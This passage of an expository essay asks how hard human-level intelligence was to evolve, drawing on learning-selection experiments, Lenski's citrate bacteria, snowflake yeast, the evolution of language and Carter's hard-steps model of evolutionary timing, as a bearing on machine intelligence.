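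Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected fruit flies for their ability to learn where to lay eggs, over 51 generations. The flies were first given two egg-laying surfaces, one of which contained a bitter substance. Later they chose between the same two surfaces after the bitter substance had been removed, and the next generation came from eggs laid on the surface that had never been bitter. Flies that remembered the bad taste therefore left more descendants, and over the generations the flies became better at learning.

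In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2003) then found that the larvae of the better learners were consistently worse at competing with other larvae. This was true whether or not they ever used their ability to learn, so the disadvantage came from having the ability. In *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) tested whether flies also suffer a further disadvantage each time they have to learn something.

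Improved learning also shortened the flies' lives. Conversely, *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that flies from lines selected for long life learned almost 40% less well when young, although the difference disappeared with age. Flies can also lose learning ability when they have less use for it. The New York Times (2014) reported that Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki made male flies monogamous, so that they no longer had to seek out females and fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations, the flies had become worse at learning.

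Breeding animals to learn faster does not always bring large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitic wasps that researchers bred to form associations quickly. The wasps improved within ten generations with only modest trade-offs, and their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps. Breeding for better learning can also fail. *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory* reports an attempt with fruit flies that changed only their climbing.

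Most of these results support the view that natural selection does not favour small, readily available improvements in intelligence. Flies, wasps and guppies all had enough inherited variation for selective breeding to work, but natural selection had not made the same changes. However, a few dozen generations of breeding mostly reshuffles variants that are already in the population. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about improvements that would need new mutations, or about changes much larger than the guppies' 15% increase in brain size.

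The drawbacks they measured affect animals' bodies. A computer program has no gut to shrink or larvae to feed, and a company can keep paying for the program's electricity for reasons unrelated to offspring. If such drawbacks explain why intelligence is rare among animals, its rarity is a poor guide to how hard it would be to produce in a machine.

### Citrate and snowflakes

Drawbacks can explain why a small improvement fails to spread when it appears, but not why some improvements hardly ever appear. Gould asked whether evolution would repeat itself from the same starting point, and biologists can test this with microbes.

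In 1988 Richard Lenski of Michigan State University started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. His laboratory has grown them in separate flasks of sugary broth ever since, moving some of each into fresh broth every day. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, the researchers take a sample every 500 generations. They freeze the samples and can revive them later to restart any population from almost any point in its past.

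The broth contains glucose, which the bacteria eat, and citrate, which they cannot eat when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species. A mutant that could eat citrate would have a food source that the others could not use. Yet Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that no population produced such a mutant for more than 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved citrate users, and it grew larger and more diverse.

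The final mutation might have been extraordinarily rare, in which case it could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have been an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells that already carried certain others. The researchers tested these explanations by reviving bacteria from different points in the successful population's history and letting them evolve again. Trillions of cells of the original ancestor produced no citrate users. Bacteria from late in the population's history evolved the ability significantly more often, which indicated that some preparatory mutation had arisen by about generation 20,000. Lenski told The Scientist, in *Evolution loves history*, that this was perhaps the most rigorous demonstration of historical contingency in evolution.

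A decade later, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that after 30 years only one of the twelve populations used citrate, and that nobody had fully worked out what had made this possible. They argue that the lineage also had to keep its potential to benefit from citrate until competition eased. A weak first version of a new ability can lose out to mutations that offer quicker gains, even if the ability would eventually be worth much more.

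*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* distinguishes two meanings of "contingent". A contingent event can be simply unlikely, or it can depend on an earlier event and be quite likely once that has happened. Citrate use was contingent in the second sense, though it still needed some luck after the earlier changes that made it possible. In the experiment this 2024 paper describes, separate bacterial populations often acquired the same mutations, and the benefit of many mutations depended on earlier ones. So evolution can repeat itself in many respects and still depend heavily on history.

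Multicellularity, by contrast, has evolved quickly in the laboratory. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) grew single-celled baker's yeast in tubes and selected the cells that sank fastest. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so this selection favours cells that stay together. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes a repeat with a dairy yeast whose ancestors separated from those of baker's yeast about 100 million years ago. Once a day, the researchers let each of ten populations settle for seven minutes and moved only the bottom 6.7% to fresh broth. All ten had formed clusters by the tenth round, after about 70 generations.

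The change can be this quick because it is small. In the "snowflake" form of baker's yeast, a single mutation disables a gene called *ACE2*, and new cells then stay attached to their mother cells. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* reports that this can happen in as little as seven days. When a cluster grows too large it breaks, and the pieces become offspring. Each piece grows from a narrow point of attachment, so its cells usually all belong to one clone. This deals with the problem of cells that profit from the group without contributing to it, without a separate adaptation. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* cites increases in cluster size of up to 20,000-fold over 600 rounds of selection.

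The outcome still depended on conditions. In a 2023 repeat, *Multispecies interactions shape the transition to multicellularity*, the dairy yeast became multicellular in a week, while baker's yeast took until day 19 and never did so without selection for settling. Natural environments rarely apply such steady pressure. According to *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, the method is not meant to copy any particular kind of selection in nature. Yeasts are also fungi, many of which are multicellular, so they may have started with some useful traits. And a cluster of identical cells is much simpler than an animal with muscles and nerves.

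The laboratory result fits the record of life. Scientific American's *Test Tube Yeast Evolve Multicellularity* gives an estimate that multicellularity has arisen at least 25 times, and *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) puts the number at over 40.

These experiments avoid the selection effect that spoils the evidence of our own origin, because the researchers would have been there to count the failures too. Ten successes out of ten imply, at 95% confidence, that a population of dairy yeast under these conditions has at least a 69% chance of forming clusters. One success out of twelve implies that a population's chance of evolving citrate use over the length of Lenski's experiment is between about 0.2% and 38%. So even an unbiased single success leaves the odds very uncertain.

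Human-level intelligence, like citrate use, has appeared only once as far as anyone knows. If it also depended on earlier changes, the step from an ape's mind to ours may have been unremarkable once those changes had occurred. The unlikely step may have come earlier, as in Shulman's suggestion about the ancestral nervous system. However, the bacteria had unused food in the flask from the first day, and it is much less clear that a more intelligent animal would always have had a similar benefit available.

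### When brains and teaching pay only together

Most animals benefit from intelligence only through what they can work out themselves in one lifetime. People also learn what earlier generations worked out. Nobody could invent farming, medicine and metalworking alone, but a child of ordinary ability can learn parts of all of them.

The effect of passing on knowledge is easy to underestimate. Suppose that each generation keeps a fraction *r* of what the last one knew and adds a fixed number of discoveries, *a*. The stock of knowledge settles where losses equal gains, at

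*a* / (1 − *r*)

If half of the knowledge survives each generation, the stock levels off at twice what one generation can discover. If 90% survives, it reaches ten times as much, and if 99% survives, a hundred times. Animals that copy each other badly therefore gain little from copying slightly better. An improvement in memory or teaching that raises *r* from 50% to 59% increases the stock by only about a fifth, while one that raises it from 90% to 99% multiplies the stock by ten.

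This can keep a species from taking either of two steps that would be beneficial together. A brain that can store a lot of knowledge uses a lot of energy, and has little to store if nobody teaches. Teaching takes time away from feeding, and achieves little if the pupils cannot remember the lesson. If each step on its own reduces the number of offspring, selection removes both. A lineage can escape if it takes one of the steps for an unrelated reason. For example, large brains might first have evolved because they helped in dealing with rivals and allies, and teaching would then have been useful because pupils were already able to learn.

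Eörs Szathmáry has proposed an escape of roughly this kind. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues recount his scenario in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), in which early *Homo erectus* faced starvation as fruit disappeared, while the carcasses of large animals lay scattered about. To use one, the finder had to tell others about food they could not see, recruit them, and cooperate closely with them. The benefit rises steeply once the group is large enough to drive predators away from a carcass. Most animal signals concern the animal's own current state, but this situation suddenly rewarded signals about absent things. *Homo erectus* already had a large brain and probably a good deal of social cunning. On Szathmáry's account, it then developed a simple protolanguage, and grammar followed around the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

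The scenario shows how brains, cooperation and communication might have begun to reinforce each other, but signals leave no fossils, so it can't be tested directly. The surviving traces are later and indirect. According to Prokopenko and colleagues, people were collecting and processing pigments such as ochre 300,000 to 400,000 years ago, and art depicting animals and people appeared around 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. Marks and images store information outside the brain, which raises *r*. So do stories, rituals and apprenticeships, which preserved law and history in many societies before writing existed, though with more errors.

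### Language as a bottleneck

Prokopenko and colleagues also argue that the genetic code and language were the only two exceptionally hard thresholds on the way to a technological civilisation. They offer this as an explanation of the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever makes dead matter very unlikely to lead to a civilisation visible across space.

Both thresholds, in their view, present the same puzzle. A code is useless without something that can read it, and a reader is useless without a code. They call a transition an *algorithmic bottleneck* if it meets three conditions:

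1. *Symbolic encoding*: symbols come to stand for functions, so that information is partly separate from the physical thing it describes.
2. *Interpretive machinery*: something appears that can turn the symbols into results.
3. *Recursive closure*: the encoded information helps to specify, maintain or regulate the interpreter.

The genetic code fits well. Triplets of DNA letters stand for amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Ribosomes and other molecules read the triplets and assemble the proteins. And the DNA contains the instructions for making those very molecules. Prokopenko and colleagues write this as a pair of equations. If *C* is the code and *I* the interpreter, the code specifies the interpreter, *I* = *f*(*C*), and an organism built by the interpreter preserves and copies the code, *C* = *g*(*I*). A working system needs a code that survives the whole circuit unchanged:

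*C* = *g*(*f*(*C*))

Selection cannot perfect one half and then turn to the other, because each half depends on the other.

In language, words and grammar are the code, and the shared habits by which people understand them are the interpreter. The third condition fits less well, because sentences don't specify a brain the way DNA specifies the ribosome. Language does shape its interpreters, since children learn grammar by hearing people talk and adults use words to teach other words, but genes build the brain each child starts with. Prokopenko and colleagues say that the analogy does not imply a strict correspondence. If so, the difficulty of starting the genetic code is weaker evidence about how hard it is to start a language.

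They explain why such a threshold would be hard to cross using evolutionary game theory, which studies how a behaviour's success depends on what the rest of the population does. One of their examples is the Stag Hunt. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but can catch a stag only with a partner. Let a share of a stag be worth 4, a hare 3 and a failed stag hunt 0. If a fraction *x* of the population hunts stags, a stag hunter gets 4*x* on average, while a hare hunter always gets 3. Stag hunting spreads only if *x* is above three-quarters. Below that it dies out, although everyone would be better off if everyone did it.

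Words are similar, because a word is useful only to someone whose neighbours understand it. Prokopenko and colleagues therefore link two games, one about agreeing on signals and the other about cooperating. Good signals make cooperation safer, and cooperation makes good signals more valuable, but a failure in either game can make both fail. They argue that such a system may contain *saddle points*, which are shaped like a mountain pass. A ball rolling exactly along the ridge comes to rest at the pass, but a ball slightly to one side rolls into a valley. On their account, the route to language is a narrow line like the ridge. Errors, cheats and competing conventions keep pushing populations off it, so most lineages end up with a stable way of communicating that never becomes a language.

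A saddle point doesn't by itself make an outcome rare. The ridge divides the land between two valleys, and if the valley that leads to language is wide, most populations will roll into it. Prokopenko and colleagues acknowledge this for the Stag Hunt, where the result depends on how large a range of starting points leads to each outcome. They do not measure that range for any real population, and they say that their analysis is not a detailed simulation of how the transitions happened. They describe a way in which language could be very hard to evolve, but they don't show that it is. They call the proposal a conjecture and warn that an account based on the one history we know may mistake features of human evolution for general laws.

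Prokopenko and colleagues can test their proposed threshold against animal communication. The honeybee's waggle dance already refers to absent things, since it tells other bees where to find food they cannot see. But a bee cannot negate a dance, put one dance inside another, or revise it later, so they conclude that bees have not crossed the threshold. They interpret recent discoveries of structured communication in birds and whales as signs that some lineages approach it and are then diverted. They may be right, but the discoveries are also consistent with the view that language evolves gradually and that whales have got part of the way. They take a sharper prediction from Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho, that human languages are close to optimal as codes and animal systems are not. If an animal system proved equally efficient without being anything like a language, that would count against using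 efficiency to mark the threshold.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also consider a sudden origin for language, which might have needed a specific combination of genetic changes, none of them useful without the rest. If the combination has *N* parts, each either present or absent, the chance of hitting on it at random falls as 2^−*N*, to about one in a billion for 30 parts. They link this to the idea, associated with Noam Chomsky, that human language rests on a single operation called *merge*, which combines two items into a set and can then combine that set with further items. Such an operation might seem to be either present or absent.

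The psychologists Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argue the opposite, that language evolved gradually by natural selection, much as the eye did. A patch of light-sensitive cells is useful before there is a lens, and a few words are useful before there is grammar. A speaker who can say only "lion" and "river" can still save a relative's life, and one who can also show by word order who attacked whom can give a slightly more useful warning. If each of the 30 changes helps somewhat when it arrives, selection can keep them one at a time, so they don't have to occur together in a one-in-a-billion coincidence. This is the same advantage of working in stages that Moravec saw in both evolution and engineering.

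The disagreement depends on whether a partial language is useful. People who speak a foreign language badly can still do a great deal with it, which supports Pinker and Bloom, although these speakers have modern brains and usually talk to people who know at least one language well. If language evolved gradually, we also need to explain why only one living species has developed it fully. A possible explanation is that each improvement requires brain tissue and years of childhood, so evolution favours it only if the benefits outweigh these demands. For most animals, which have little to say to each other and few reasons to trust what they hear, the early improvements may not have been useful enough.

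Individuals can change gradually even when there is a threshold in what groups can achieve. In the calculation above, *r* can rise smoothly from 90% to 99% while the stock of knowledge grows tenfold. Prokopenko and colleagues also expect a long period of gradual accumulation before each bottleneck. A sharp break between human culture and everything else therefore does not show that the biology behind it made an improbable leap.

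## What the timing of evolution's major steps suggests

Every step on the way to human intelligence must have happened for us to exist, but the dates of the steps are still evidence of how likely they were, even for steps that happened only once. As the Sun grows brighter, Earth will probably become too hot for complex life in about a billion years. Life has had roughly four billion years, so intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through the period in which it could have appeared. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this timing is a strange coincidence unless intelligence hardly ever evolves.

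### Carter's three cases

Carter compared how long evolution would take, on average, to produce a scientific civilisation on a planet like Earth with how long such a planet stays habitable. The first duration assumes that the planet stays habitable for as long as evolution needs. Mutation and selection determine the first duration, and the rate at which a star burns its hydrogen determines the second, so there is no evident reason for them to match. As Shulman and Bostrom reconstruct the argument, nobody knows enough biology to estimate the first duration directly, so we should start with a very wide range of possible values, of which those between one and ten billion years are only a small part.

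Carter ruled out the possibility that intelligence usually evolves in much less time than a planet has available, since civilisations should then appear early. For example, if intelligence arose at random after an average wait of 100 million years, the chance that it had still not arisen after four billion years would be e^−40, or about four in a billion billion.

If evolution usually takes about as long to produce intelligence as a planet stays habitable, our late arrival is unsurprising, but the two durations match only by coincidence. Carter thought this coincidence too unlikely to accept.

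He was left with the case in which evolution usually needs far longer to produce intelligence than a planet stays habitable. Nearly all planets with life then become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the rare exceptions, intelligence must still have evolved while the planet was habitable, so the inhabitants will find, as we do, that it took a time comparable to the planet's habitable lifetime. The apparent coincidence is then an observation selection effect.

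The dates count heavily against the first case but barely distinguish the other two. Among planets that are habitable for 5.2 billion years and where intelligence evolves, an arrival around the 4.2-billion-year mark is only 1.6 times as likely if the average wait is four trillion years as it is if the average wait is four billion. Carter's preference for the third case therefore rests almost entirely on the range of values he started from, in which very long waits make up a far larger share than waits of a few billion years. Anyone with a reason to expect the average wait to match the habitable period, perhaps because slow changes in Earth's environment set the pace of evolution, can reasonably prefer the second case.

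### Why hard steps look alike

Carter supposed that a few of the changes leading to intelligence were *hard steps*, each of which would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. Whether a step is hard depends partly on the time allowed. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen. Other necessary changes may be easy and happen soon after they become possible.

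Suppose that a hard step has the same chance of happening in every year, with an average wait of *b*, and that the planet is habitable for a much shorter time *T*. The chance that the step happens in time is about *T*/*b*. For two independent steps, the chance that both happen is about (*T*/*b*₁) × (*T*/*b*₂). But if the second step cannot happen until the first has, only half of this counts, because the steps would have come in the wrong order half the time. With *n* steps there are *n*! possible orders, of which one is right, so the chance of completing them all is about

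*T*^*n* / (*n*! × *b*₁ × *b*₂ × … × *b*ₙ)

On the planets that succeed, the dates of the steps are like *n* points dropped at random on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, counting the time left after the last step, and each piece has an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1). The waiting times determine how many planets succeed but don't affect the dates that a successful planet's inhabitants find.

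For example, if four hard steps are all completed within a habitable period of 5.2 billion years, the five gaps, including the time left over, average 1.04 billion years. If each step has an average wait of 52 billion years, the chance of completing all four in time is about 4 in a million. If the average wait is 520 billion years, the chance falls to about 4 in ten billion, but when all four are completed, the gaps still average 1.04 billion years.

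Robin Hanson illustrates this with locks, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone must open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks have from one to five dials and take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. With unlimited time, we could guess fairly well which lock was which from how long each took to open. But suppose each person has only an hour, and we hear only from those who open all five. The two easiest locks will have taken them about as long as usual. The third will have taken 0.20 hours on average, and the fourth and fifth 0.24 hours each, which is also the average time left at the end. A lock with an expected time of a million years would have taken these people just as long, on average, as the fourth and fifth.

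### How many hard steps

The dates limit how many hard steps there were, though they can't show how hard each was, because a long series of hard steps would usually leave little time at the end. On average, the last of *n* hard steps comes *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the habitable period. Carter first took this period to be the Sun's hydrogen-burning lifetime of about ten billion years, of which nearly half had passed. This suggested one hard step, or perhaps two. Later climate models reduced the estimated time remaining from about five billion years to about one. That would mean about five-sixths of the habitable period has passed, and Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight steps.

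Within that range he settled on five steps if life began on Earth, or six if it began on Mars. After the origin of life, his candidates are photosynthetic bacteria about 3.5 billion years ago, complex cells by 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction about 1.2 billion, large animals about 0.6 billion, and humans. These steps are about 0.8 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.86 billion that the formula gives for six steps in six billion years.

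This agreement is weak evidence, because the formula gives only averages. With four steps in 5.2 billion years, the standard deviation of a gap is about 0.85 billion years, nearly as large as the average gap. Carter warns against taking the fit too seriously. The fossil record also contains many events, so it is not hard to find a few that are evenly spaced.

The evidence against large numbers of hard steps is much stronger. If 80% of the habitable period has passed, the chance that *n* hard steps would all be complete by now, given that they are all completed before the period ends, is 0.8^*n*. For seven steps this is 21%, as Hanson calculated. For twenty it is about 1%, and for a hundred about two in ten billion. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that our ancestors cannot have got through hundreds of hard steps by luck. There may have been a few very lucky steps, but between them evolution must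 have progressed at roughly its ordinary speed.

The formula also implies that long-lived stars should have far more than their share of civilisations, because the chance of intelligence grows as the *n*th power of the time available. A star with 90% of the Sun's mass lasts about 30% longer, which nearly triples the chance if there are four hard steps. Red dwarfs, the small, dim stars that make up about three-quarters of all stars, can last a trillion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if their planets were as suitable as Earth, intelligence would be between 10^4 and 10^10 times as likely to evolve on one of them, depending on the number of steps. It would then be very odd that we orbit a yellow star. They therefore predict that something makes planets around red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth, a prediction that might be tested with climate models.

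### From dates to odds

Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how hard they were. The four steps in their main case are the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They take Earth to have become habitable 4.2 billion years ago and to stay habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. On their dates, life appeared by 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells by 1.8 billion, sex by 1.2 billion and intelligence at roughly the present day.

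Before using the dates, they gave the average wait for each step a *log-uniform* prior, which makes every tenfold range equally probable. An average wait of one to ten billion years, for example, is as probable as one of ten to a hundred billion. The shortest average wait they allowed was about five minutes, less time than bacteria take to divide, and the longest was 10^10 billion years. They used Bayes's rule to update on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only observe a history in which all the steps finished in time.

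The table gives the probability, before and after this update, that the waits are short enough to give intelligence a better than 1-in-100, 1-in-10^12 or 1-in-10^24 chance of evolving on a planet like Earth.

| Steps included | Better than 1 in 100 | Better than 1 in 10^12 | Better than 1 in 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 0.42 → 0.026 | 0.66 → 0.25 | 0.94 → 0.68 |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 0.27 → 0.0022 | 0.51 → 0.059 | 0.84 → 0.30 |
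| Life, complex cells, sex, intelligence | 0.18 → 0.0003 | 0.39 → 0.014 | 0.71 → 0.11 |

When all four steps are included, there is an 89% probability that the chance per planet is below one in 10^24. The observable universe contains about 10^24 stars, so we could easily be alone in it.

This result arises because the dates rule out short average waits but not long ones. A step that took two billion years almost certainly does not have an average wait of ten million. But once all the average waits are much longer than the habitable period, they cancel out of the calculation, so the dates fit an average wait of a trillion years as well as one of a trillion trillion. How far the probability spreads toward long waits therefore depends only on the prior's upper limit, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they chose arbitrarily.

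They also calculated how low the limit would have to be to change the conclusion. With four steps, limiting each average wait to about 63 billion years gives a 10% probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance of evolving on a given planet. Lowering the limit to 10 billion years raises that probability to 50%. For a better than 10% chance per planet, the corresponding limits are about 16 billion and 4 billion years.

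Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such low limits unreasonable when so little is known about how the steps happened. They use proteins to show how long a random search can take. A chain of 300 amino acids can take more than 10^285 shapes, and finding a particular one by random trial would take far longer than the age of the universe. Most real proteins fold within seconds, because evolution has favoured chains whose physics guides them to the right shape. Before life began there was no selection to provide such guidance, so the origin of life may have needed a similarly long random search. This is a good reason to allow for enormous waits before the first step. The argument is weaker for later steps, because selection was already operating, unless the necessary changes were useless until they were all present.

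The fall from 0.18 to 0.0003 therefore mainly reflects how firmly the dates rule out quick steps. It also depends on the dates used, which are uncertain. In a version with only the origin of life and complex cells, using exact dates gives a probability of about 4% that the chance of completing both steps is above 1%. That probability rises to 16% if life could have taken anywhere from zero to 900 million years to appear, and complex cells another 800 million to 2.8 billion years.

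Discovering a second, independent origin of any of the steps would change the conclusion more, because it would rule out extremely long waits for that step, as the many origins of multicellularity already do for that change. Moderately earlier fossils would not be enough, since even complex cells three billion years old would be compatible with an average wait of more than a trillion years. The calculation also assumes that the Self-Indication Assumption is wrong.

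In *A Lonely Universe*, his commentary on the paper in *Inference*, Lineweaver objects to the whole approach. He compares it to timing a crow on puzzles of unknown difficulty. Forty minutes into a 50-minute session, the crow has solved several, and we infer that the ones it solved quickly were easy and the others hard. That inference applies to other planets only if they also have crows. Complex cells, sex and human-like intelligence belong to our own lineage's history, so Lineweaver sees no reason to expect them elsewhere. He likens the calculation to using the date of the Great Vowel Shift, a change in the pronunciation of English, to estimate when it will happen on other planets.

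Lineweaver agrees that human-like intelligence is rare, and disputes only that anyone can calculate how rare from our own lineage's history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if much easier routes to intelligence existed, most civilisations would have taken one, so we should expect to find an easy route in our own past. But there could still be many equally hard routes, as Sagan suggested. A thousand routes as hard as the one in the 4-in-a-million example would make intelligence nearly a thousand times as common, without changing the dates that each civilisation finds in its own past.

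### The early start of life

Life appeared on Earth within a few hundred million years of the first oceans. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) argues that this early start does not show that life begins easily. If several hard steps had to follow before observers could evolve, only planets where life began early would have had time for them. Observers would therefore usually find that life began early on their planet, even if it hardly ever begins at all.

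An early start is still some evidence, and the astronomer David Kipping worked out how much. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treats the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence as two random processes whose rates are both unknown. He then compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly, relative to Earth's habitable period, with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. If the first sign of life dates from a short time *t* after Earth became habitable, the evidence favours a quick start by a factor of at least

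*T* / (2*t*)

This factor can be explained by treating the steps as points on a line of length *T*. If both steps are hard, the points fall at random, and the chance that the first lands within the opening stretch *t* is about 2*t*/*T*. If life starts quickly, it will almost certainly appear within that stretch.

Fossils 3.7 billion years old give odds of 3.8 to 1 in favour of life starting quickly, and disputed chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago give 8.7 to 1. *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) uses a recent estimate, based on genes and fossils, that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. This raises the odds to 13 to 1, above the 10 to 1 that statisticians conventionally call strong evidence. If Earth will stay habitable for another 1.8 billion years instead of 0.9, as a newer study suggests,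 the odds rise to 15 to 1. Kipping cautions that the new date may prove wrong, and that Earth-like conditions may be rare even if life starts quickly in them.

The figure of 13 to 1 also depends on treating everything after the origin of life as a single step. With *n* hard steps in all, the chance that the first falls within the opening stretch is about *nt*/*T*, and the odds drop to *T*/(*nt*). If the origin of life was one of five hard steps, as it might be in Carter's scenario, the same date gives odds of only about 5 to 1. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, also conclude that life could be very rare despite its early start. They reason from everything an observer knows, while allowing that the observer might have known something else. Even at 13 to 1, a chemist who had thought a slow start a million times as likely as a quick one would still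 think it about 77,000 times as likely.

Kipping's 2020 analysis gives odds of only 3 to 2 that the evolution of intelligence is rare. That is close to the factor of 1.6 in the comparison of a four-billion-year wait with a four-trillion-year one. It is far from the conclusion of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who count more steps and use a prior that allows much longer waits.

An easy origin of life might weaken the evolutionary argument for AI. If at least one step in evolution was hard, this makes it more likely that the hard step came later, possibly in the evolution of brains.

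### Hard steps since the chimpanzees

The hard-steps model limits how many hard steps could have occurred recently, which matters more for machine minds than how life began. Suppose that there were four hard steps and that our ancestors completed the last of them within the past few million years. The other three then fall at random over the previous 4.2 billion years. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about 6 million years ago, so the chance that any of those three came after the split is about

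3 × 6 million / 4.2 billion ≈ 0.4%

Even with seven hard steps, it is below 1%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude with high confidence that there has been at most one hard step since the split. The last hard step is an exception because only easy steps remain after it. Intelligence therefore follows fairly soon, and any civilisation should expect its last hard step to be in its recent past.

The change from ape to human therefore probably did not need two extremely improbable steps, such as one for grammar and another for abstract reasoning. But it could have needed one, and the formula puts no limit on how improbable that step was.

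Timing limits the likely number of hard steps less tightly over longer periods. If nervous systems are 600 million years old, the same calculation gives a 37% chance that at least one hard step besides the last has occurred since they appeared, and a 6% chance of two or more. The convergent evolution of clever birds and octopuses provides further evidence about this period. Shulman and Bostrom see the two kinds of evidence together as a reason to doubt that intelligence was extremely hard to evolve once there were nervous systems. Neither kind rules out a single hard step after the split from chimpanzees.

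### Catastrophes and dead ends

The calculation assumes that hard steps are permanent. In *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) examined what happens if catastrophes can undo them. In one version they modelled six steps, each with an average wait a thousand times as long as the planet's habitable period, and looked only at histories that ended in intelligence. When frequent catastrophes threatened only the first two steps, the second followed the first almost immediately. When more complex life was more vulnerable, the intervals between the later steps shortened towards the present.

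In this model, if the next step is slow to come, a catastrophe will probably undo the previous one first. Most successful histories are therefore ones in which the next step happened to come quickly, even though catastrophes do not make the steps easier.

This could undermine the limit on recent hard steps. Suppose our ancestors' lineage faced extinction once every 10 million years on average, and extinction would have undone the next-to-last hard step. In successful histories, the gap between the last two steps would then average about 10 million years and be shorter than 6 million years about 45% of the time, compared with 0.4% in the simple model. Nobody knows the true rate, and related species might have preserved the step if one lineage died out. Shulman and Bostrom considered this objection and thought plausible rates of catastrophe would not matter so much, because longer stretches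 of time also give hard steps more chances to happen.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall suggest that earlier researchers may have overlooked some hard steps because the steps came too close together. Replicating molecules, chromosomes and the genetic code all appeared within a few hundred million years, so in the simple model they cannot all have been hard. The same applies to the rapid changes of the past 500 million years, from the first large animals to language. In a model that includes catastrophes, all of these steps could have been hard.

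Some astronomers have proposed that intelligence evolves readily, with no hard steps, but arrived late on Earth because disasters kept setting life back until they became less frequent. One example is gamma-ray bursts, which are intense flashes of radiation from space. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled this with five steps that each take about a tenth of Earth's habitable period, so that 97% of planets would produce intelligence if nothing interfered. They found that the model fits Earth's history poorly. Gamma-ray bursts mainly affect life on land and in shallow water, yet complex cells took well over a billion years to evolve in the oceans, and complex animals took about another billion. Vertebrates also reached land only about 340 million years ago, whereas fossils should show land animals evolving early and dying out repeatedly if disasters had been the main obstacle.

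Evolutionary dead ends can speed up the observed steps in the same way catastrophes can. If an inferior version of an innovation usually appears first and occupies its niche, intelligence evolves only where the better version happened to come quickly.

Shulman and Bostrom describe another kind of dead end that the dates would not reveal. Nervous systems might evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that cannot be extended to human-level intelligence. That first form would fill the available niches and keep out any better one. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but on those that did, the dates would look the same as if nervous systems were easy to get right. In *Try-Menu-Combo Filter Steps*, Hanson calls this a "try-once" step because there is only one chance for it to succeed on each planet, whereas a step in Carter's model can succeed at any time while the planet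 is habitable. AI researchers could also settle on a design that works well at first and cannot be extended, but they can abandon it and try another.

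## Whether Earth's changing environment set the pace

Carter found it hard to think of anything that could have delayed our arrival, so he ruled out the possibility that intelligence usually evolves quickly. Mills and colleagues, a group of Earth scientists and astronomers, replied in *Science Advances* in February 2025 that geologists can easily identify a cause of delay. For about nine-tenths of its history, Earth had too little oxygen for people to breathe. They propose that there may have been no hard steps. Each major change in the history of life would then have come reasonably soon after conditions on Earth first made it possible, and humans would have come late because Earth became habitable for them late.

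They offer this as a testable alternative. They do not claim that they have refuted the hard-steps model or that the evolution of *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. But if they are right, the four billion years before us make intelligence look harder to evolve than it was, because much of that time went into changing the atmosphere, which programmers don't have to wait for.

### Five candidates

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps. All eight include the origin of life and the origin of humans. Six include complex cells, five include oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and four include animals. They used these five steps as their working list. Photosynthesis evolved in bacteria outside our line of descent, but we depend on the oxygen it produces.

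The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 that a hard step must be essential for intelligence, have happened only once and depend on many genes. They included the last condition because a trait built from many genes should leave traces even in descendants that lose it, so a second origin would be difficult to miss.

On the least disputed evidence, the gaps between the five steps average 0.84 billion years, with the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 billion and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4 billion. Mills and colleagues grant that this spacing fits the hard-steps model. The gaps are more regular than the model would usually produce, since steps that fell at random would be this evenly spaced in fewer than one history in five. But some authors, including Hanson, have treated roughly even spacing as a sign of a hard step, so the regularity partly reflects how people chose the candidates.

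### Why a change might appear only once

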